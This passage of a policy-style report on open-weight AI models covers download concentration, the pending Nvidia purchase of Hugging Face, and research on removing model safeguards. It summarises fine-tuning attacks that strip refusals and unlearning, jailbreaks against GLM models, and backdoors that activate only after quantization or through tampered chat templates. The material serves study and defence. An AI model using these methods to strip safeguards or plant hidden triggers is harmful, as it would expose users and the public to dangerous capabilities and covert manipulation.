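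This describes exposed servers well, and it fits the download data too. SentinelLABS also concludes that the uniformity is dangerous, because a flaw in how programs handle one popular format could affect half the hosts at once. That seems right for integrity harm. The same fix would apply to all the affected hosts, but it would have to reach owners whom nobody can identify and who may not be paying attention.

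The scan cannot show how typical these machines are. It misses anyone who runs a model on a laptop with Ollama's default settings, and anyone who uses LM Studio or llama.cpp directly. The people it finds either wanted a public server or exposed one by mistake, and we can't learn much from either group about someone who misuses a model at home and doesn't want to be found.

### Who owns the main hub

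On September 3, 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the hub behind most of these numbers, for $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), put the site's size at more than 3 million models and 18 million users. He promised that it would stay open to models from every developer, that users could choose their own cloud provider and chips, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. He made no promises about how the site will rank models in search results or decide which ones to remove, the powers that matter most for safety measures.

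Nvidia supplies the whole industry and increasingly takes part in it. It has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, more than any other company by its own count, and has invested nearly $50 billion in AI laboratories, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face already employs core maintainers of llama.cpp, the most important local runtime. If the deal goes through, one company will sell the chips, publish models, run the hub and employ some of llama.cpp's core maintainers.

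The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Reuters cited two people familiar with the inquiry, and both the department and Nvidia declined to comment. The deal had not closed as of December 4. It still needs regulators' approval, and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left his post for part of November and has since returned. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that the upheaval had not derailed the plan.

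The sale could change how willing Hugging Face is to act, though it would not change how many downloads pass through the hub, at least at first. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, which gives it a reason to keep popular models available. But it is also an American company that depends on the US government for export licences, so the government would have more ways to put pressure on it than on an independent Hugging Face. It is hard to guess which influence would be stronger. If the government pressed the hub to remove Chinese models, downloads would shift to ModelScope, which already distributes them and is outside American control.

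### What a small number of developers can do

Because downloads are concentrated among a few developers, fewer of them have to be persuaded to adopt safety measures. Two companies account for roughly 70 percent of the language-model downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, and adding a handful more would cover nearly all the largest models. If Alibaba filtered dangerous material out of the training data for its next Qwen model, most new derivatives would probably start from the filtered version within months. No other actor in the supply chain can change that many models with one decision.

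The decision has to come before release, though, because Alibaba cannot recall the copies people already have, whatever its market share. Old models also stay in use. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, still had more downloads than any other model of its size in May 2026, so a safer successor has to compete with its developer's earlier models.

A leading developer also cannot count on staying in the lead. Mistral and Meta both lost first place among new derivatives in about a year, without anyone trying to push them out. A developer that made its models noticeably less useful for the sake of safety might lose its lead faster. An agreement would therefore have to include the likely successors as well as the current leader. Most of the candidates are Chinese, so the agreement would depend heavily on Chinese companies and the Chinese government.

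A more basic problem with reading these figures as coverage is that the formula requires shares of *harmful* use, which none of these groups measured. Qwen accounts for 46 percent of downloads, but it could account for 80 percent of the misuse or 5 percent. Sexual images of real people come from image models, which Lambert and Brand left out, and often from small derivatives below Longpre and colleagues' threshold.

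Download shares are a better guide for integrity harm, because the potential victims are ordinary users, who make up most of the people downloading. LM Studio Community handled about a sixth of the downloads of recent models. If it published everything an outsider needs to rebuild and check its files, many people would be safer without having to do anything.

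## Experiments on safeguards built in by the developer

A few developers produce most of the models that people download, so a decision by these developers to build in a safeguard could have a large effect, provided the safeguard is good enough. A safeguard built into the weights is included in every copy of the file, whether or not the user agrees to it. But users may try to remove it, and researchers can test how well it resists removal by trying to remove it themselves in a laboratory.

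### Attacking a model on a budget

In a tampering experiment, researchers take a model that has a safeguard and act as the attacker, modifying its weights within stated resource limits. They then measure how well the modified model performs on dangerous tasks and on other tasks. They include the other tasks because a developer could make any model safe by making it useless, and because an attacker gains little from removing a safeguard if doing so ruins the model.

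Researchers usually count the budget in training steps and in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In each step, the training program runs a batch of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran one of the longest such attacks. Each of their batches held 16 passages of 2,048 tokens, so one step covered

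16 × 2,048 = 32,768 tokens

and the full attack of 305 million tokens took close to 10,000 steps. It kept two Nvidia H200 chips busy for about 17 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to about $100.

Researchers avoid testing a model's danger by asking it to help make a weapon, so they use substitute tests. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology, laboratory techniques and the history of biological weapons. The answers are harmless in themselves, but a model that can answer the questions can probably also provide more dangerous information. The test has a flaw, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, while random guessing should score 25 percent. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a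 second version in which the model is never shown the options side by side.

A failed attack shows only that these researchers, with this budget, failed. Someone else may know a better method.

### Refusals, and attempts to make safeguards stick

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, is the most familiar safeguard. Anyone who has the weights can remove it cheaply without making the model noticeably worse. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing it increases dangerous capability more in larger models. Refusal training therefore hides more dangerous capability in each new generation of models.

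Refusals are easy to remove because the underlying knowledge is still in the model's weights. Unlearning methods target that knowledge. In one such method, circuit breaking, the developer trains a small add-on to the model using two sets of text. For harmless text, the training penalises any change in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. For dangerous text, the training pushes the activations at right angles to their original direction, which should scramble the information that later layers would have used.

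Tamper-resistant training goes a step further and puts a simulated attacker inside the training process. Write θ for the model's weights and A(θ) for the weights after the attacker has finished with them. In outline, the developer looks for weights that minimise

L_useful(θ) − λ × L_harmful(A(θ))

Each L is the model's error on a set of tasks, and λ is the weight on the second term. The first term keeps errors on ordinary tasks low. The second favors models whose errors on harmful tasks stay high even after the attack. Training this way takes a lot of computation because the developer has to simulate attacks repeatedly. It also doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that weren't simulated.

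In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR, the best-known method of this kind, and reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. According to O'Brien and colleagues, two other groups then found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their own comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate. They reported that attackers could consistently undo the field's existing techniques within several hundred steps, and often far fewer.

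Unlearning worked no better. Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods.

When O'Brien and colleagues attacked only with prompts, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no biological purpose. The small business that fine-tunes Qwen on its customer emails could therefore undo an unlearning safeguard by accident, without showing the model any virology.

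Most of the disappointing results came from people who had not invented the defence they tested. Attackers can read the inventors' paper and try attacks the inventors didn't think of. A new claim of tamper resistance therefore probably deserves little trust until at least one other team has attacked the same model weights.

### Keeping the knowledge out of the training data

If a developer filters dangerous documents out of the training data, the model never acquires the knowledge in them, so the developer doesn't have to remove it later. The difficulty is finding those documents among hundreds of millions of others at a price the developer will pay.

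O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and passed the filter without further review. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 examples to tell risky biology from ordinary biology and everything else, then read the remaining 8 percent or so and approved or rejected each document.

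Running the word search first saves computation, because the search uses almost none and the classifier then processes only the text that the search flags. The classifier used 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model. The complete filtering run took a day and a half on 80 chips, or about $9,000 at the same assumed rental price.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one with unfiltered data and the others with filtered data. In the main comparison, the filtering for most of the text skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged, 8.42 percent of the total. Only one version used the classifier to keep some flagged documents, and only in the last phase of training, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. The main results therefore come from a blunt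 filter that discarded a lot of harmless science.

The filtering still worked well. On the harder version of the questions, the filtered models scored no better than chance, and on general tests they did as well as the unfiltered model. They substantially resisted the full attack of 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the unlearning methods withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change their knowledge of risky biology.

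The researchers also tested whether teaching the model false biology worked better than leaving it ignorant. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the model's score, perhaps because text that only sounded like biology helped it guess.

Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied with a question. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking resisted this, so the two methods complement each other. However, no defence or combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

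O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool could simply read it, so the model adds less. This is only partly reassuring, because a novice may not understand the passage or know which papers to trust, and these models are good at explaining things. Models also increasingly come with search tools, so supplying information at run time is becoming normal.

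### OpenAI attacks its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a less hopeful result about filtering. The OpenAI team was testing gpt-oss-120b before its release.

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the halving mattered, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained on the full datasets. The two models score about the same on general tests, so gpt-oss should have done worse at biology if the halving had worked. After training both models not to refuse, OpenAI found that gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

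Casper and colleagues contrast this with the result from *Deep Ignorance* and conclude that filtering may depend heavily on how the developer does it. The contradiction is probably smaller than it looks. Halving a dataset still leaves the model with thousands of chances to learn what is in it, whereas O'Brien's filter was meant to remove the subject altogether. O'Brien's team also trained the same model with and without the filter, so they could attribute the difference to the filter. Gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models, and other differences between them could have hidden a modest effect. Wallace and colleagues themselves say that restoring the filtered documents might have made their attack stronger. Their result does show that developers can't assume a filter has worked just because they applied it.

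The study mainly simulated an attack by someone who had technical experts, OpenAI's own training tools and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. The team first removed the model's refusals. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking contests.

The attack, carried out by a well-funded team, raised the model's biology scores substantially. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it led by a point. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and from giving the model a browser. O'Brien's filter can't stop a model from finding information through a browser.

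The attack barely improved the model's hacking ability. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges, the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, which required chaining several steps together, the model failed every time unless it had hints. It mismanaged its time, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with security in particular.

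OpenAI concluded that even the modified versions stayed below "High", the level at which its own policy demands stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An outside organisation, METR (2025), had reviewed the method while the work was under way. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. The review was narrow by design, since OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI said it had fixed its threshold for biology internally in advance, but it did not show METR what the threshold was. METR could therefore check how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model dangerous, but not how dangerous it would have had to become to stop the release. (METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review.)

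### Why biology and hacking differ

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge that only a small share of documents contain. A model can't easily infer how a particular virus behaves in a particular animal, but it can learn how to be rude from almost any sample of the internet. Their own tests are consistent with this, since models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Casper and colleagues make a similar distinction, although they add that filtering has also failed for some very narrow scientific topics.

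Hacking skill seems hard to remove by filtering training data. To write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, a model needs to read code closely, understand how memory works, run tools and keep trying when an approach fails. A programmer who fixes bugs needs the same skills. A developer could delete every hacking tutorial from the training data and still end up with a model that can do most of the work of writing an exploit. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

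Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offers something close to a natural experiment on filtering initial training data. According to the company's announcement, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is everything a developer does after the model's long initial run through web text, including practice by trial and error. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. If both reports are right, the initial data did not change, so a filter on it had no opportunity to prevent that increase.

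The doubling followed deliberate training. Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. So a developer has some control over a model's hacking skill through what it chooses to train after the base model is finished. Results from another open model, Kimi K3, weakly support this. The US and British AI institutes tested it in July 2026 on 41 exploit-writing tasks, and it never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached that outcome on an average of 20 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

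Even if a developer declines to train its model in hacking, others can do that post-training themselves. In 2025, OpenAI simulated an attacker who gave a model extra training in hacking, and the model barely improved. A year later, Z.ai made large gains from such training, with a stronger base model and presumably much more practice material. Z.ai is a developer rather than an attacker, but its result makes it risky to assume that a capable base model will stay bad at hacking because its maker didn't train that skill, since a well-resourced actor could do so instead.

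### Tests of the GLM models

Several organisations have tested the publicly downloadable versions of open models after their release. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on rented servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, and that its hacking skills were similar to those of a closed Anthropic model from February.

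CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, each with an openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals. The jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, and it refused none of them. In these tasks, the model receives a flawed version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and is told to build the most powerful exploit it can.

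None of those ten tasks stated a harmful purpose, and a security researcher might set the same ones. The refusals depended on how a request was worded, so an attacker who writes like an engineer doesn't need to remove the safeguards. This may also explain how GLM-5.2 can be fairly resistant to published jailbreaks and still be easy to use for hacking. In June, a security consultant described Russian-language forums where hackers discussed how easily they could get the model to help them, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

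GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Anthropic tested the successor, GLM-5.3, and reported the results in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). It found that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the simulated tests.

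Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and one of its comparisons favors Claude. The same techniques failed against Claude, but Claude runs on servers where Anthropic can add filters outside the model, and a downloaded GLM-5.3 has no such protection. The finding about capability has better support because testers with no product to sell agree with it. CAISI's September 17 assessment ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

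Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can use these skills too. Because of that benefit, a developer can't simply train the model to refuse all exploit work.

### What a laboratory budget says about real attackers

O'Brien's attack cost perhaps $100 in computing, so resistance to it doesn't demonstrate much by itself, as the researchers acknowledge. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more for very little extra. The researchers think an attacker would have more trouble getting suitable text to train on. WMDP, the collection their attack drew on, cost more than $200,000 to create, and they guess that good material for a real attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

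The work needed to undo filtering would stop ordinary users and many skilled developers. But as with removing refusals, somebody has to do it only once. Filtering delays attackers longer than unlearning does because the first attacker has to do more work. Nobody has measured how long the delay would be outside a laboratory.

OpenAI's attacker is closer to the attackers governments worry about, and a failed attack with a budget in the millions is much better evidence. But METR notes that the threat model excluded anyone with more resources, such as a biotechnology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the weights. A developer's test also covers only the attacks possible at the time. Gpt-oss will stay as it was in August 2025, while training methods, search tools and collections of practice tasks keep improving.

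In other respects, the attackers in these experiments are more capable than most real ones. Wallace and colleagues had skills that few criminals have, and they observe that a novice could not have assembled some of their biology data. A model can also score highly on written questions without making its user competent in a laboratory. These experiments may well overstate what a lone amateur could achieve in biology. There is less reason to think they overstate it for hacking, because both the test and the crime consist of getting a program to run on a computer.

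### What filtering costs a developer

Filtering takes very little computing power, but a developer would worry more about mistakes. A filter that removes too much can weaken the model in ways that standard tests miss. If it removes too little, the developer may find out only at the end of a training run and might have to start again. Casper and colleagues also think it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from fewer examples, need much stricter filters. O'Brien's models don't help answer that question, because they were small, were never trained to hold a conversation and were not competitive with other open models of their size.

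The evidence has not grown much since then. In late 2026, Tse and colleagues cited three studies as evidence that filtering is durable, all from 2025. One of them describes the toxicity filter that did not consistently help in O'Brien's tests. Tse and colleagues also mention attempts to confine selected capabilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer withholds at release. So far, these attempts work only at small scale. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter their data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had published precise details of what their filters removed or how well they worked. People at those companies may already know how well filtering works for large models.

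The commercial cost of leaving dangerous biology out of a model looks bearable. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of how to work with pathogens, and those who do could get a separate version under supervision. But a company that left out hacking skills would give up one of the things it competes on, because the same skills help sell coding assistants. Z.ai put "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" in the title of its GLM-5.3 announcement. According to Axios, the model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, beating leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

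Displacement limits filtering too. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, an open model from another developer already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's score, so even if OpenAI had filtered perfectly, a determined user could have downloaded a competitor's model instead. Filtering could still prevent the next generation of models from containing more knowledge of dangerous biology than the current one, but only if all the leading developers did it.

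## Tests of converted and compressed model files

A developer's safeguard helps home users only if it still works after compression and the repackager does not alter it. A repackager can also introduce new problems, by accident or on purpose.

### What a repackager can change

A repackager can change anything in a GGUF file, including the parameters, vocabulary, descriptive labels and chat template. Anyone who opens the file can read the labels and template, although few users do, but inspecting the model's billions of parameters is unlikely to reveal whether they have been altered.

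Honest repackagers also make choices that users can't see. Liu and Tsai found that the name "Q4_K_M" doesn't determine how precisely the quantizer stores each part of the model. A repackager may also run the model on sample text of their choice and use the resulting measurements, called an importance matrix, to control which parameters the quantizer rounds most carefully.

Compression can break a model. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library, covering every coding-capable file of up to 8 GB in 15 model lines. Seven of them each solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. When asked for a one-line function, a 2-bit version of a Qwen coding model began its answer with "program9 demon1 bil mess". Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same parameters, so the compression recipe had ruined these models,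 not corruption of the files. Adding an importance matrix raised the 2-bit Qwen model's score from zero tasks to more than 100. Two months after the test, Ollama's library still offered all five files unchanged.

A missing template can do similar damage. Two popular files of another coding model had no template, so the runtime used a generic one, and the files solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

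### Whether compression weakens refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for files that would pass a quality check but fail a safety check. Kadadekar tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. The formats included AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that rely on sample text and are used mostly by people with powerful graphics cards. In nine combinations, quality held steady or improved while the model refused harmful requests at least 10 percentage points less often. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ files. The worst was a GPTQ version of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which refused 68 points less often than the original although its quality score had gone up.

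| Format | Approximate bits | Files tested | Quality held but refusals fell by 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

An AI judge scored the last column. The column before it uses Kadadekar's other measure of refusals, which gave somewhat larger drops. The GGUF formats at 4 bits and above, including the Q4_K_M format that many home users run, barely changed refusals.

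Other audits have found that compression makes models refuse less, refuse more or stay the same. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation based on tests of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer to harmful requests, a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued the answer 24 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the original. Given jailbreak prompts, a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 35 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the original. It also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test.

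Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Rounding shifts each parameter slightly, so Kaya made copies with the same shifts in shuffled order, or with random noise of equal size. On average, these copies behaved almost like the originals. Copies with the real rounding errors doubled showed roughly double the effect, and copies with the errors reversed tended to move the other way. The effect therefore comes from the specific errors in each file, so two files with the same number of bits can behave differently. Q4_K_M did not significantly change either of the two affected models. Even at half the real rounding error, Llama complied about 6 points less often, although a standard check of how well it predicts text would probably have shown no change.

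Kaya's 8-bit copies worded most of their replies differently from the originals, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the changes in both directions roughly cancelled out. If a compressed model answers a question that the original refused, that may be one of these changes, so a single example is almost no evidence that compression made the model less safe overall.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, reported much larger losses. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests. Depending on the compression method, the rate rose to between 17 and 42 percent at 4 bits and between 37 and 82 percent at 2 bits. But three of the four methods also fine-tune the model while compressing it, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself, so rounding probably caused only part of the loss. When the fine-tuning text consisted of ten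 harmful examples, those three methods produced 4-bit models that complied with 71 to 85 percent of requests, so a careless or malicious choice of fine-tuning text can do more damage than the compression.

Results for very small models at very few bits are hard to interpret, because a broken model can look dangerous or safe depending on how the test scores gibberish. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) found that a 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfil 78 percent of harmful requests, up from 57 percent, but 42 percent of its replies were repetitive nonsense. The study of Hugging Face's supply chain by Chen and colleagues seems to have had the opposite problem. Its introduction says that jailbreaks succeed more often at 2 bits, but in its detailed results the success rate often drops suddenly, especially in two tiny models.

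This matters little to someone who wants harmful answers, because deliberately removing the model's refusals works better and costs very little. It affects ordinary users and businesses who assume that the compressed model behaves like the one the developer tested.

### Compressing a model without losing its safeguards

Q-resafe is also the name of a repair method. The original model and its compressed copy answer the same prompts, and the copy is then trained towards the original's answers, changing only the parameters that matter most for safety. In the main 4-bit test, this reduced harmful compliance to 1.8 percent and took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. *Q-realign* (2026) makes the repair part of the compression step. It restored the refusals of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model within 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. This method would suit the small business that weakened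 Qwen by accident.

Other researchers try to prevent the damage instead. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) proposes protecting the parameters that matter most, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) adds safety to the objective that the compression optimises. The second paper also cites a finding that models can recover up to 83 percent of "unlearned" information after compression. Unlearning already failed against light fine-tuning, and this finding indicates that it can also fail under compression, without any further training.

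The Q-resafe experiments covered AWQ and three other methods but not the GGUF formats, so a typical repackager couldn't simply apply the repair. A repaired file would also differ from a plain conversion of the original, so anyone checking the file by rebuilding it would find a mismatch unless the repackager published every detail of the repair.

### Models that misbehave only when compressed

An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. A group led by Kazuki Egashira showed this in 2024, but their attack worked only on simple rounding schemes. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended it to the GGUF formats. The attacker publishes only the full-precision model, and the bad behaviour appears in the converted file when an unsuspecting repackager converts the model with the normal tools.

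A model can be prepared so that it behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. One such version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detectable security flaws essentially all the time at full precision, compared with 72 percent for the original model, but only 20 percent of the time at 4 bits. Another mentioned McDonald's in fewer than 1 percent of its answers before compression and in 87 percent afterwards. A version of Qwen2.5-3B complied with 8 percent of jailbreak attempts before compression and 94 percent afterwards, with almost no change in its score on a general knowledge test. A single prepared model could target nine GGUF formats at once.

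The attack works only if people choose the prepared model. An attacker would need inside access to Alibaba to do this to Qwen's official release, so they seem more likely to use an attractive fine-tune from an unknown uploader.

Adding a little random noise to the parameters before compression restored secure code in Egashira and colleagues' tests, but the right amount differed between models, and too much made the model worse. *ReQOR* (2026) aims to repair such models using only harmless prompts, since a defender won't know what the attacker planted. *AGENTQ* (2026) studies the same threat in models that operate tools. For detection, it recommends running the model at full precision and at each level of compression and flagging any difference, preferably while also searching for phrases that trigger the behaviour. A checker would have to compare rates over hundreds of prompts, because a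 test that flagged every changed reply would also have flagged Kaya's benign 8-bit copies.

### Tampered chat templates

The chat template runs every time the user sends a message, before the model reads anything, so someone who edits it can insert hidden instructions into the conversation without changing the parameters. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues tested this on 18 models in four runtimes in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026). When a message contained a phrase the researchers had chosen, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 percent to 15 percent. Without the phrase, the models answered normally. In a separate study, *BadTemplate* (2026), tampered templates also worked without retraining.

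Fogel and colleagues uploaded several tampered files to Hugging Face, and its security scans flagged none of them. The researchers later took the files down. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, but neither had committed to fixing it by the time the study was published.

This attack should be relatively easy to catch, because a template is short, readable text. A checker can extract it and compare it with the developer's version, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does so. But organisations often customise templates for good reasons, so a strict comparison raises many false alarms. Software could instead search for suspicious patterns, such as a template that checks the user's message for a particular phrase and then adds an instruction. This would have caught the two tampered files in their evaluation, but Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker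 could disguise the pattern.

People could also read the templates. In April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks, and would then only have to read new ones. A hub or runtime could then warn users about any template that nobody had reviewed.

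Templates can carry safety instructions too. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, combining such a template with a safety-focused system prompt raised refusals of malicious prompts by an average of 12.5 percent. This could help a business that runs a model for customers, but someone running the model at home can replace the template.

### From pickle to safetensors

Before these subtler attacks appeared, the main worry was ordinary malware. Developers used to publish most models as pickle files, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so loading a malicious file can be enough to infect the computer. In 2022 Hugging Face introduced safetensors, a format that contains a list of names, sizes and positions followed by raw numbers. The loading program only copies the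 numbers into memory and has no instructions to carry out.

Safetensors spread because the files load faster and switching took users almost no effort. Hugging Face ran the hub and the most popular software library for using its models, so it could make the new format the library's default. Users typed the same commands as before and got a safer file. GGUF doesn't use pickle either, and Fogel and colleagues estimate that it makes up about 89.5 percent of the quantized models distributed on Hugging Face. Few home users who run compressed language models now need to load a pickle file. Pickle files remain mainly in older repositories and in research code that nobody has updated.

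Scanners typically look for calls to functions that a model has no reason to use, so they can miss a dangerous function that isn't on their list and can flag a harmless but unusual model. Hugging Face combines several checks, including one for malware signatures, one for unsafe pickle instructions and two from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. All of them missed Fogel and colleagues' templates, but none was designed to read templates, so the test doesn't measure how often they miss malicious pickle files.

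Programs that use a safer file format can still have vulnerabilities. Until May 2024, llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, ran chat templates without restricting what they could do, so a malicious GGUF file could run code on the user's computer. The maintainers fixed this, but a template can still give the model hidden instructions, because templates are designed to insert text.

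### Tracing a file back to its original

A checker who wants to compare a file with its original must first know which model that is. The simplest way is to trust what the uploader declares. In the supply-chain study, Chen and colleagues examined 378 popular text models by hand. Of these, 177 declared a parent, and 172 of the declarations were right. Another 79 models had a parent but didn't declare one. Declarations therefore identified

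172 ÷ (172 + 79) ≈ 69 percent

of the derived models. Some of the gaps are plainly oversights, since even Google's gemma-2b-it didn't name the model it came from. Hugging Face's form also has no option for a simple change of file format, so people leave the field blank or pick the wrong category.

Declarations can also be ambiguous. Stalnaker found 16,477 that gave the parent model's name but not its owner. Often the parent is obvious, but 39 other models shared the name of the well-known "roberta-base". In 675 cases, the declared parent was the model itself.

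A checker who compares parameters doesn't need to trust anyone. Patodiya found the same broken file in Ollama's library and in three Hugging Face repositories with unrelated names. Patodiya could identify two of the copies by their hash, a file fingerprint that changes if a single byte does. The third had different descriptive fields, so identifying it required comparing the parameters. Exact matching works for copies and faithful conversions, but fine-tuning changes the parameters, so a checker then has to measure how similar the two models are and decide how much similarity is enough to conclude that one descends from the other.

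Researchers also try to identify models from their answers, which doesn't require access to the parameters. Patodiya cites a study that found such checks unreliable when someone substitutes a quantized version or makes the swap only some of the time. Relying on the parent model an uploader declares still takes the least effort, but it fails most easily when the uploader has something to hide.

### How far repackagers could act as a lever

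Repackagers are well placed to test for integrity harm. Only 61 publishers made the 198 popular repositories that Liu and Tsai examined, and Longpre and colleagues found that LM Studio Community alone accounted for about a sixth of recent downloads. Testing is also quick. Patodiya's test of whether a file works takes about 30 seconds, so testing the whole set of 305 files would take two and a half hours.

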